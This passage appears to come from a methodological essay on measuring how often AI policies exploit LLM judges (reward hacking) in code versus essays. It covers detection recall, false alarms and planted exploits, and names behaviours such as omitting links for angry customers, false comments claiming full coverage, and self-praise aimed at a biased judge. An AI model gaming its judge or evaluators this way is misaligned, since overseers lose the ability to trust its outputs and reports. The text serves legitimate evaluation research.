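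One advantage of relative increases is that recall cancels out if there are no false alarms and recall stays constant during training, because $t_2R/t_1R = t_2/t_1$. Even a large difference in recall between domains would then leave the 43% and 301% unchanged. False alarms don't cancel out, so with the second judge from the advice example, a true rise from 3% to 12% would appear as a rise from 16% to 19%, an increase of 20% instead of 300%.

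In this study, a program can directly check which multiple-choice answer the model picked or whether the sales total reached the quota. Detection is less direct in the customer-service and email settings, because no single conversation or email proves an exploit. For customer service, the exploit rate is the share of angry customers who didn't get the link minus the share of friendly customers who didn't, with negative results counted as zero. This rule can create false alarms. If a model accidentally left out the link in 10% of conversations regardless of the customer's mood, its measured exploit rate would average about 1.7% by chance, given 100 conversations of each kind.

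The study does a good job of making detection more equal, but only because its non-coding exploits are specific actions that a rule can identify. None of the settings tests whether a model has learned to impress a judge with padding, flattery or a confident tone. So the results can't show whether exploitation of judges is more common in essays or in code.

### How to make a fair comparison

A fair comparison would train one policy on both coding and essay tasks, with the same judge and the same amount of training. The judge would read the programs without running them, so that the reward for code depended only on the judge's impression. The developer would also use the same definition of exploitation in both domains. For example, she could count bad outputs that the judge passes and compare their frequency before and after training.

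She could then use the code to test how well the methods for essays work. Experts, auditors and other judges would assess the programs without seeing the hidden tests, just as they assess essays without an answer key. Suppose the judge passes 900 programs, of which 200 are bad according to the hidden tests. Auditors who can't see the tests flag 60 of the bad programs and 35 of the 700 good ones. Their recall is 30% and their false-alarm rate is 5%, so they report that 10.6% of the passed programs are bad when the true figure is 22.2%.

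Existing results suggest such a test would reveal many misses. Zhou, for example, found that 16.4% of wrong programs got past all three model judges. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a search for a program to merge overlapping intervals. The candidates passed every visible test, and their average score from the judge reached 0.97, but their correctness on hidden checks fell to 0.667. The winning program wrongly merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, yet the judge gave it full marks and cited the faulty line as a reason.

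False alarms would matter too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested models that decided whether code met its specification without running it. They rejected a substantial share of correct programs, and more elaborate instructions made this worse. If the developer tested only bad programs, she would not see these false alarms.

Auditors' recall for code may not apply to essays, so an evaluator should also plant similar exploits in both domains. For example, the evaluator could add a false comment to a program saying that it handles every input, and a false sentence to a literature review saying that it covers every trial. Suppose auditors find 45% of the planted exploits in code and 30% of those in essays. If their recall for real exploits in code is 30%, a rough estimate for essays is 30% × 30/45, or 20%. This assumes that real exploits are harder to find than planted ones by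 the same factor in both domains, which may be wrong.

The developer could also plant a bias in the judge, as Wang and colleagues did. Their judge gave a bonus for self-praise, which a policy could include in a program's comments as well as in an essay, so she could compare the share of these exploits that auditors found in each domain. But self-praise is easy to recognise, so she would have to repeat the test with subtler biases before relying on the result.

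The auditors' expectations can also affect the comparison. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* describes how doctors may monitor patients more closely when they know which treatment the patients received. Auditors will always know whether they are reading code or an essay, and they may search harder in code if they expect to find exploits there. The developer can at least give them the same time for each output and hide which outputs contain planted exploits and which come from before training.
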